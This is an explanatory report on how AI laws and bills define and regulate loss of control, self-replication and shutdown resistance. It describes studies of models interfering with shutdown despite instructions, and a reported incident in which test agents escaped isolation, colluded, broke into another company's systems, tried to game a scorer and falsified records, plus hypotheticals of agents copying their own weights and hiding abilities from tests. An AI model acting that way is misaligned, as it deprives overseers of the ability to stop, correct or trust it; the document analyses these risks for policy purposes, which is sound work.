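# How the law treats loss of control, self-replication and shutdown resistance in AI systems

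## What loss of control means and which laws address it

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The European Union, several US states, China, South Korea and Vietnam have adopted rules that bear on this risk, and members of the US Congress have proposed others. Many of these rules require a company to assess the risk before it releases a model. Some require a human supervisor, a working means of shutdown, or a report after something has gone wrong. Only a few let a public authority order a halt.

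An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. Suppose a company lets a coding agent change its software. The agent makes thousands of changes, faster than the staff can check them, and by the time someone notices a fault, nobody can tell which changes to undo. The company still owns and pays for the agent, but it has lost control of what the agent does to its systems.

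Two behaviours would make a loss of control much harder to end. Autonomous self-replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and runs there without human authorization. For example, an agent might rent a server and install a copy of its own model, which keeps running after the company switches off the original. Shutdown resistance means that a system avoids, delays or defeats an attempt to stop it. An agent with an unfinished task might disable the command that would end its session. Neither behaviour requires anything like a wish to survive. A system rewarded in training for finishing tasks may resist a shutdown because it would prevent the system from finishing.

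Researchers disagree about how serious a failure must be to count as "loss of control". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found that some writers use the term for a permanent loss of human oversight and others for temporary deviations from intended behaviour. The paper's own definition covers AI systems that developers use inside the company. It says people have lost control if they cannot constrain, audit, reverse or halt the system's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. According to the paper, there have been no catastrophic cases so far, so lawmakers lack the accident statistics they have for cars or medical devices.

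Loss of control matters to the law because courts and regulators give orders to people and companies, and an order to stop a machine works only if whoever receives it can stop the machine. With most machines, they can. But a developer whose model runs as unauthorized copies on strangers' servers cannot obey a shutdown order, however large the fine.

Milder versions of this difficulty already occur. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, meaning nobody had the authority, and mostly technical for agents. Two language models coded the incidents under a protocol that Perez fixed in advance, so the percentages are best read as rough.

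### What tests have found

The most widely cited figures on self-replication come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models' success rate on simplified versions of tasks needed for self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute ran these tests in controlled settings and considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where a system would have to complete many steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The tests also don't show whether models would attempt these tasks unprompted, because the testers assigned them. The figures date from 2025, and developers have released considerably stronger models since.

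The evidence for shutdown resistance differs in that the testers did not ask for the behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a US non-profit, reported more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked on a series of simple tasks and learned partway through that its computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown and went on working. In the worst case, this happened in 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

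The rate varied greatly between models and with the wording and placement of the instruction. This variation is evidence against a fixed drive for self-preservation. It offers regulators little reassurance, though, because nobody can certify a shutdown procedure that works or fails depending on how an instruction is phrased. Perez sees real engineering progress on resistance but no robust solution.

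### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could attack computer systems. It reduced safeguards to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, without access to the internet or to one another, but many of them got around these controls. They set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

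Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on July 19 and connected the intrusion to its own agents the next day. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure.

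It is less clear who stopped the agents than the first statement suggests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack as winding down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, but the investigators do not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face's defence may therefore have been only part of the reason. Agents also kept working their way into OpenAI's own network until July 19, when the company began to stop the test runs that were still active.

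OpenAI and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood, published their findings on August 26. METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. In July OpenAI had said the agents were trying to steal test solutions, whereas METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's August account allows for both motives.

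What OpenAI knew beforehand matters more for the law. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of this, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized OpenAI's technical report as an account of signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* concluded from the same report that alignment, meaning the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions, had failed as much as security had.

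The independent investigation is also relevant to how far an overseer can trust an agent's records. More than 7% of the transcripts in the sample contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although the falsifications were small and easy to spot. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the planned remedies, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood. The investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI tools that they described as often unreliable for much of the reading.

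By the definition used here, this was a temporary loss of control. OpenAI could still end the runs and lock the research model away, and it did both, but for more than a week it didn't know there was anything to stop. A legal duty to install an off-switch would probably have made little difference in July, but a duty to monitor agents during internal tests might have helped a good deal.

### Kinds of instrument and the parties they bind

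A rule's force depends first on the kind of instrument that contains it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds the people and companies it names. In the United States, "regulation" usually refers to detailed rules that an agency writes because a statute requires it to. In the European Union, a regulation, such as the AI Act, is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state. China's "measures" are closer to American regulations, since ministries and agencies issue them under existing laws.

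A voluntary code binds only those who sign it, and often only weakly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has some indirect force because it gives signatories a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Other companies must show compliance by other means. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 has no such statute behind it. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it consists largely of voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits.

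An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but it cannot create new ones, and a later president can revoke it. Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 deals with advanced AI models and agents. As Perez points out, it does not settle who may order a company to halt a deployment, and its section on frontier models contains an express statement that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release. A bill is a proposal that creates no duties until the legislature passes it and the president or governor signs it, or the legislature overrides a veto.

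A second question about any rule is whom it addresses. For example, a hospital might use software to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The company that trained the underlying model is the model developer, the company that built the software on top of it and sells it under its own name is the system provider, and the hospital is the deployer. (EU law calls both companies "providers", the first of a model and the second of a system.) Each can stop something different. The hospital can switch off its own installation, the software company can disable its product for all customers, and the developer can cut off access to a model that it hosts. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

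US state laws on the most advanced AI models focus on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. California's earlier SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that rent out computing power. The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers as well as on the providers of models and systems.

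The July incident fits this scheme badly. OpenAI was both developer and user, and the main model had never reached a customer. Hugging Face, which stopped the activity on its own servers, had none of the three roles. Laws that apply only when a model reaches the market would not cover such internal use. Laws that address only the developer also give no role to the party that may notice the problem first.

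### Where the instruments stand in December 2026

The table separates instruments that already impose duties from those that will later and those that may never. The state laws define a "frontier developer" as a company that trains models using more than a stated amount of computing power. A "large" frontier developer also exceeds a revenue threshold.

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Addressee | Legal force | Date of application |
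|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | European Union | Model providers, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | Regulation in force | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | European Union | System providers and deployers | Regulation in force, duties not yet applicable | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
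| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Union | Model providers that sign | Voluntary code | Published July 2025 |
| SB 53 | California | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Statute in force | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Chiefly large frontier developers | Statute, not yet applicable | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Frontier developers | Statute, approved in 2026 | January 1, 2027 by the state's default rule, unless the act sets another date |
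| AI Basic Act (framework act on AI) | South Korea | AI developers and companies that offer AI products or services | Statute in force | January 22, 2026 |
| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | South Korea | Developers and providers of "intelligent information" technology and services | Statute in force | December 10, 2020 |
| Law on Artificial Intelligence | Vietnam | Developers, providers and deployers | Statute in force | March 1, 2026, with transition periods for existing systems |
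| Interim measures on generative AI services | China | Service providers | Agency rules in force | August 15, 2023 |
| Measures on human-like AI interaction services | China | Service providers | Agency rules in force | July 15, 2026 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | China | Developers, service providers and users | Non-binding guidance | Published September 2025 |
| Executive Order 14,409 | United States | Federal agencies | Executive order | June 2026 |
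| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | United States | Operators of the costliest commercial AI systems | Bill in House committee | None |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Developers that train models above 10^26 operations | Bill in the House | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | United States | Anyone who develops or distributes such systems | Bill in committee | None |

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. In July 2026, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which are systems in listed uses such as hiring, or in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's best-known clause on stopping, which requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure, is one of the postponed duties and will not apply before December 2027.

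An instrument's place in the table also does not show whether it imposes a duty to stop anything. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven impose a binding duty of this kind. The rest deal mostly with assessment, disclosure and reporting.

The federal bills will soon lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though its sponsor hoped it would pass before the deadline. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous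 year. Senator Bernie Sanders already plans to reintroduce his proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act may return in a different form. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The main change is to the bill's limits on state law. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes Trahan's revision as a federal floor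 that would leave more protective state laws in place.

The state statutes remain in force until Congress acts, but an executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws in court. The White House then released a legislative framework, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the administration has no power to displace state law on its own. A developer in California therefore has to comply with SB 53 now, and one that falls under New York's RAISE Act has until January 1 to prepare.

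## How laws define loss of control, self-replication and shutdown resistance

How a law defines the danger determines whether a company must assess a risk, report an incident or obey an order. Legislators have defined loss of control in three ways. A definition by capability covers what a model could do, even if it has never done it. A definition by behaviour covers what a system did, even if nobody was harmed. A definition by outcome covers only harm of a certain size, or the risk of such harm. Most legal instruments mainly use one of these definitions but include elements of the others.

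To see the differences, suppose an AI developer gives one of its own agents a long programming task and a cloud account with a payment card. The agent rents a server abroad, copies its model's weights there and starts a second instance of itself. (Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.) The copy works on the task for two days and harms nobody. Then an accountant asks about the rental charge, and the staff shut the copy down.

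### Capabilities: what a model could do

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

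This standard changes as the technology advances. Read literally, it means that a model that can copy itself may count as having high-impact capabilities at release but no longer count once better models appear, even though it can still copy itself. The Act limits this problem by presuming that any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

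The Act mentions self-replication in recital 110, which is part of its preamble. The recital lists dangers that deserve attention, including unintended control problems when a model departs from human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also mentions tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but it creates no duty of its own.

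Annex XIII contains the criteria for designating a model below the computing threshold as one with systemic risk, a decision the European Commission makes. As CSIS notes, this lets the EU cover smaller models that US laws with fixed thresholds generally cannot. Most of the criteria measure size or reach, such as the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and the number of business users. One criterion concerns test results and includes the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The annex mentions neither self-replication nor resistance to shutdown, so a small model that could copy itself would have to qualify under these more general criteria.

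In the case of the copied agent, the Act's categories depend almost entirely on the model rather than on what the agent did. If the model exceeded the threshold, the provider already had the extra duties before the agent rented a server. If it did not, the Commission could consider the agent's two days on a foreign server as evidence of autonomy.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, defines loss of control in Appendix 1 as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is one of four risks that signatories must always consider, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The possible causes the appendix lists include self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

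The Code's definition sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't require the loss of control to be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organization Apollo Research, compared it with other prominent definitions. They found that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both written by large groups of experts, describe a situation with no clear path to regaining control. The copied agent arguably fits the Code's definition, because for two days nobody knew the copy existed, so nobody could direct or stop it. It doesn't fit the definitions in the two expert documents, because the staff shut the copy down once they found it.

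#### The Code's lists of capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1 also lists sources of systemic risk in general. It distinguishes between what a model can do (capabilities), what it tends to do (propensities) and what its configuration and surroundings allow it to do (affordances). The lists are open-ended, and a provider may have to consider sources they leave out.

The Code lists long-horizon planning as a capability, in the same entry as forecasting and strategising. The agent in the example needed this capability because it had to rent a server, move a large file and start a new instance, and would have achieved nothing without completing every step. A separate entry covers the capability to self-replicate, self-improve or modify the environment in which the model runs, and another covers evading human oversight. The entry on "self-reasoning" includes a model's ability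 to recognize a test. This ability matters for all the other capabilities because a model that recognizes a test can hide what it can do. The Code's definition of deception mentions a model that notices an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

The list of propensities includes power-seeking, "goal-pursuing" and harmful resistance to goal modification. The lists never mention shutdown resistance by name, and resistance to goal modification is the closest entry. This probably matters little, since the definition of loss of control covers the inability to shut a model down. Another entry covers models that collude with other AI systems, which fairly describes the OpenAI agents that set up a shared message board in July. The list also includes "lawlessness", meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have.

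The Code covers resources under affordances, which include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, as well as the level of human oversight and the model's vulnerability to theft. These entries concern resources that a model already has, whereas the worrying part of the example is that the agent acquired a new one, by renting a server with the cloud account and payment card that the developer had granted it.

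The three lists help prevent the common mistake of treating the ability to do something as a forecast that it will happen. The UK AI Security Institute's replication tests, for example, measured only ability. Propensities are harder to establish, as Palisade's shifting results on shutdown resistance showed.

For this reason, Stix and colleagues recommend that companies and governments focus on where a system is deployed, what it has access to and what it has permission to do, rather than on its capabilities and propensities. This is sensible in the near term, because a developer can withhold a payment card today without knowing whether its agent would misuse one. But this approach cannot replace a capability test, because a capable agent may find access that nobody meant to give it.

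The Code also defines "self-exfiltration", which means that a model accesses its weights or associated assets in secure storage, or transfers them out of it. The copied agent meets this definition as soon as the weights leave the developer's storage, and the Code treats self-exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is harmed. The definition would not apply if the developer had already published the weights, because the agent could download them like anyone else without breaching secure storage. If the agent copied only its instructions, memory and tool settings, and the new instance kept calling the model on the developer's servers, the weights would not have moved. A provider could still argue about whether the copied files were "associated assets", but it could also stop the new instance by cutting off its access to the model.

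#### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) is more direct about replication and resources. China Daily quotes its warning that AI could one day suddenly become far more intelligent. Such a system might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so come to compete with humanity. The EU's list of affordances does not quite cover a system that obtains resources for itself.

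The copied agent did two of the four things in this warning without showing signs of self-awareness or obviously seeking power. The framework presents all four together, as future possibilities that nobody can rule out. A regulator who waited for all four to appear would miss a case like this, which requires much less than a leap in intelligence.

The framework comes from a standards body and is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat it as a roadmap for standards and as evidence of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. They think it shows growing concern about loss of control. Whether that concern leads to binding rules depends on Chinese ministries.

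### Behaviour: what a system did

Two bills in the US Congress define loss of control by what a system does. The more recent is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. In the text that Lieu published, the central term is "covered incident", because such an incident would trigger both a report and the government's power to issue an emergency order. There are four kinds:

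- "Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the system.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- "Concealment of a capability, intention, or action" by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples: acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its own operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized "access to the model weights of such technology".

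This bill has the clearest provision on shutdown resistance of all the instruments discussed here. Under it, an agent that disables the command to end its session has interfered with a shutdown instruction, regardless of harm and even if it gained only another minute of work. Perez observes that the rules that already require some means of stopping a system rarely specify how to deal with one that resists or evades a stop.

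The wording also covers people as well as machines. The item on concealment requires that the system do the concealing, but the item on sabotage does not specify who or what must do the sabotage. It therefore seems to cover an employee who blocks a shutdown order to keep a profitable service running. That may be deliberate, since the shutdown fails whether a person or the system blocks it.

The bill's definitions do not mention self-replication. The closest item is unauthorized access to the weights, which an agent usually needs before it can copy itself. This item seems to cover the copied agent, but the bill introduces it as an example of a system that "pursues" an unintended goal. If the agent copied itself only to finish its programming task sooner, the developer could argue that the agent was pursuing the intended goal and that only its method was unintended. The text supports that argument,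 but it also supports two replies the government could make, that obtaining the weights was itself an unintended goal or that Congress had listed it as sufficient.

Goals are also hard to prove. Even OpenAI and METR gave different first accounts of what the agents in the July attack were trying to achieve, and an official deciding on an emergency order would probably have less time and evidence than they did. The item on concealment avoids part of this problem because it requires a hidden action, whatever the agent's final aim. But two days without detection do not prove concealment, since there may have been no monitoring system to notice the rental.

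Because the definition refers to intention, it also fits poorly when an operator instructs an agent to spread copies of itself across the internet. The operator intended that goal, but the copies may be just as hard to stop as those of an agent that acted on its own. If the agent later blocked a lawful shutdown instruction, the item on sabotage would still apply.

#### The exclusion for tests

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and researchers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. Without this exclusion, each of Palisade's successful trials would have been a covered incident if the model and its operator were large enough for the bill to apply.

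The July incident that prompted the bill began as a test, and Anadolu Agency concluded that it would not necessarily have triggered the proposed law. The bill's text leaves this open to argument. Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that an evaluation continues until somebody ends it.

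A second limit may matter even more. The bill applies only to companies that meet the cost and revenue thresholds and also offer "such technology" to outsiders. Read strictly, that condition excludes any model that its developer uses only internally, however dangerous, including the model behind most of the July activity. The copied agent would be excluded for the same reason if it ran on an unreleased model.

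#### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario shares several phrases with the later House text but is much broader. A system qualifies if it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators" or "operates beyond the scope" they intended. The definition also covers a system that acts against its instructions or programming, changes its safety constraints without authorization, pursues unintended goals, or "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". It ends with a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

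The copied agent easily fits the Senate definition, since nobody intended it to rent servers or run in two places, but so do many other cases. If a shop tells its customer-service chatbot never to offer a refund and the chatbot offers one, it has acted against its operator's instructions, so on a literal reading the shop has experienced a loss-of-control scenario. The House bill avoids this result by counting actions against instructions only in a high-stakes context. A court might also narrow the Senate version by reading the word "otherwise" in the catch-all as a sign that all the items must involve harm to humanity. That reading would be too narrow, because it would exclude the copied agent as well as the chatbot.

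Stix and colleagues warn that unclear definitions encourage false alarms over events that fall well short of a loss of control. The definition in S. 2938 carries this risk, though the bill's purpose reduces it. The bill would set up a federal programme to test advanced models and estimate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are, and an overbroad definition there would mainly inflate the counts. The same wording in a law on emergency shutdowns would let an official halt a service over a mistaken refund.

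S. 2938 has a separate category for "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, such as by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert a shutdown mechanism. The bill's list of adverse incidents also includes any attempt to cause another incident on the list, so an agent that tried and failed to block its own shutdown would still interest the testers.

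Self-replication appears only in the provisions on a plan that the Secretary of Energy would send to Congress, as one of several behaviours for the plan to analyse. Long autonomous operation appears only in the definition of artificial superintelligence. To meet that definition, a system must also match or exceed people at most tasks and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could circumvent human control, so an agent that only plans well over several days would not qualify.

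### Outcome: what harm could follow

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. During that incident, the model must also be providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

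Evading control therefore matters under the definition only as one possible cause of a catastrophe. The statute does not define it further, so it could include anything from hiding a file to running on a stolen server. The definition's scope depends mostly on its numerical thresholds. According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first of the state measures to add loss of control to the list of risks. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, followed it. An earlier version of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100, but the final version and the other three measures set it at 50.

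The copied agent evaded its developer's control, but whether it posed a catastrophic risk depends on what such a copy could foreseeably have done. If the model was good at breaking into computer networks, the developer would struggle to deny the risk. The same two-day incident would fall outside the definition if the model could do little beyond routine programming. SB 53 therefore still relies on a capability assessment, because a developer must know what the model can do to judge what might follow from an escape.

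People outside the company may also never learn of the incident. SB 53 makes loss of control a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer could learn from the copied agent that its safeguards had failed, revise its view of the catastrophic risk, and still have no duty to report the event as a loss of control.

SB 53's definition suits a single large accident better than a system that spreads. The harm has to arise from one incident. If ten thousand copies each stole $200,000, the total would be $2 billion, but the text has no rule for deciding whether that is one incident or ten thousand. The damage also has to be to property. A week-long shutdown of a port could cost businesses well over $1 billion in lost sales without damaging much of their property. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to "economic damages", which would probably include such losses. SB 53 also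 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which could matter for military or intelligence agents.

The federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of this definition. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and specifies that a fall in share prices is not a loss of property. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, because loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But the bill's definitions do not explain what loss of control means, and researchers use the term in incompatible ways, so it is unclear which incidents would count. The copied agent would probably be covered anyway, under a separate item on the unauthorized removal of model weights, which also requires no injury.

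A threshold based on harm keeps the law away from trivial malfunctions and gives companies a number to work with, but it doesn't measure how hard a loss of control is to stop, which also affects how serious it is. Stix and colleagues rank scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt. They call an event that is easy to contain a "deviation", one that causes great damage and is hard to contain "bounded" loss of control, and one that is permanent and as severe as human extinction "strict" loss of control.

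The copied agent is at most a deviation on that scale, and a law could ignore it with little consequence. Suppose instead that the accountant had not asked about the charge, and that after a month there were 500 copies in twenty countries, still harming nobody. Persistence would be far greater, but SB 53's definition doesn't measure how hard it would be to regain control, so the increase would matter only as evidence about future harm. The Code of Practice comes closer to measuring this, because it treats a risk as more systemic when it can materialize quickly, set off chain reactions or prove difficult to reverse.

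The table shows which of the texts name the four elements that would turn a brief escape into a lasting one.

| Instrument | Self-replication | Shutdown resistance | Long-horizon planning | Resource acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 110 | Named | Not named; general reference to problems of control | Not named | Not named; mentions tool use |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Not named | Not named | Not named; includes level of autonomy | Not named; includes the tools a model can use |
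| Code of Practice, Appendix 1 | Named | Indirectly, through inability to shut down and resistance to goal modification | Named | Indirectly, through access to tools and computing power, and power-seeking |
| China's Framework 2.0, warning quoted by China Daily | Named | Not named | Not named | Named |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill), definitions | Not named; includes unauthorized access to own weights | Named | Not named | Not named |
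| S. 2938 (bill) | Only in the provisions on a plan for Congress | Named | Only as long autonomous operation, in the definition of superintelligence | Not named |
| SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk | Not named; includes evading control | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), definitions | Not named; includes removal of weights | Not named; includes loss of control, undefined | Not named | Not named |

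## Duties to assess and reduce the risk before and during use

A developer usually finds out before anyone else whether its model can copy itself or resist a shutdown. The European Union, California and South Korea therefore require developers of the most capable models to look for serious risks themselves and manage any they find. New York will do the same from January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. They differ mainly in what the developer must do if the risk is too high, and in how far they cover models used only by the developer's own staff.

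### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 imposes four duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing such as red-teaming. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattacks. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the computing threshold, so its first contact with the regulator may come during training.

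The article does not mention loss of control, and CSIS notes that it gives no details about how to comply. But when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This matters most for companies that have not signed the Code of Practice, because signatories have already committed to address the risk.

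### The Code's procedure, applied to one model

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. As an example, suppose the developer of an invented model called Heron has signed the Code and plans to sell access to the model in Europe. Heron is unusually good at long tasks without supervision.

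The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives an unredacted copy but does not have to approve it, so the company sets the standard by which it will later judge Heron.

During training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance. Halfway through, Heron completes programming tasks that take a skilled person a full day. The company decides whether this result calls for a deeper assessment right away. Either way, it must carry out a full assessment before release.

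The full assessment begins with a list of risks, which must include loss of control. For each risk, the company must write scenarios of how things could go wrong, such as a coding agent copying Heron's weights to a rented server. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, and again the company decides what that means. If nobody thinks of an agent that works through a contractor's account, the company may never test for it.

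The Code is more demanding about the tests themselves, which must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. Testers must try to draw out Heron's full abilities, guard against it hiding them, and give it the kind of tools it would have in real use. They also need enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. Outside evaluators must normally run tests too, though the company's own staff do much of the testing.

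Suppose Heron obtains a server and starts a working copy of itself in 45 of 100 attempts. The company combines this result with incident data, forecasts and other evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Because nobody knows how often a model with Heron's scores would escape in practice, the company has to rely heavily on its own judgment.

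#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the Code governs this decision. For loss of control, the company must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. The Code does not specify the levels. For example, Heron's developer might set its top tier at self-replicating successfully in 50% of attempts, and decide that a model at that level is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

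The company must also apply a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or the model may get around a safeguard. The company has to treat Heron as if it had reached the top tier if the margin is ten percentage points, but not if it is three. The company chooses the margin but has to explain its choice to the AI Office.

At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so reaching the top tier does not necessarily end a project. If Heron's successor passes 50%, the company can add a higher tier and argue that new safeguards make the risk at the old top tier acceptable.

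#### Holding back or withdrawing the model

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company must take whatever steps are necessary to reduce it. These include withholding the model, restricting access to it, and withdrawing or recalling it. The company must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

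Suppose the company applies the wider margin. It postpones the release, limits Heron to a monitored internet connection and runs the tests again. This time Heron copies itself in only 5 of 100 attempts, and the company decides to proceed. The new safeguards may have worked, or Heron may have recognized the second round of tests and held back. The company has to judge which explanation is right when it has already announced a launch date that it would like to keep.

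The Code's security rules treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, like a disgruntled employee. The company must track every device that stores Heron's weights and try to prevent unauthorized copying. The Code recommends a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to reduce the risk that Heron copies its own weights. OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox in July, so a company that uses one can still fail to contain its model.

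The company must normally send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases Heron. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It includes the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The Office can ask questions, but Heron can go on sale before the Office has read the answers.

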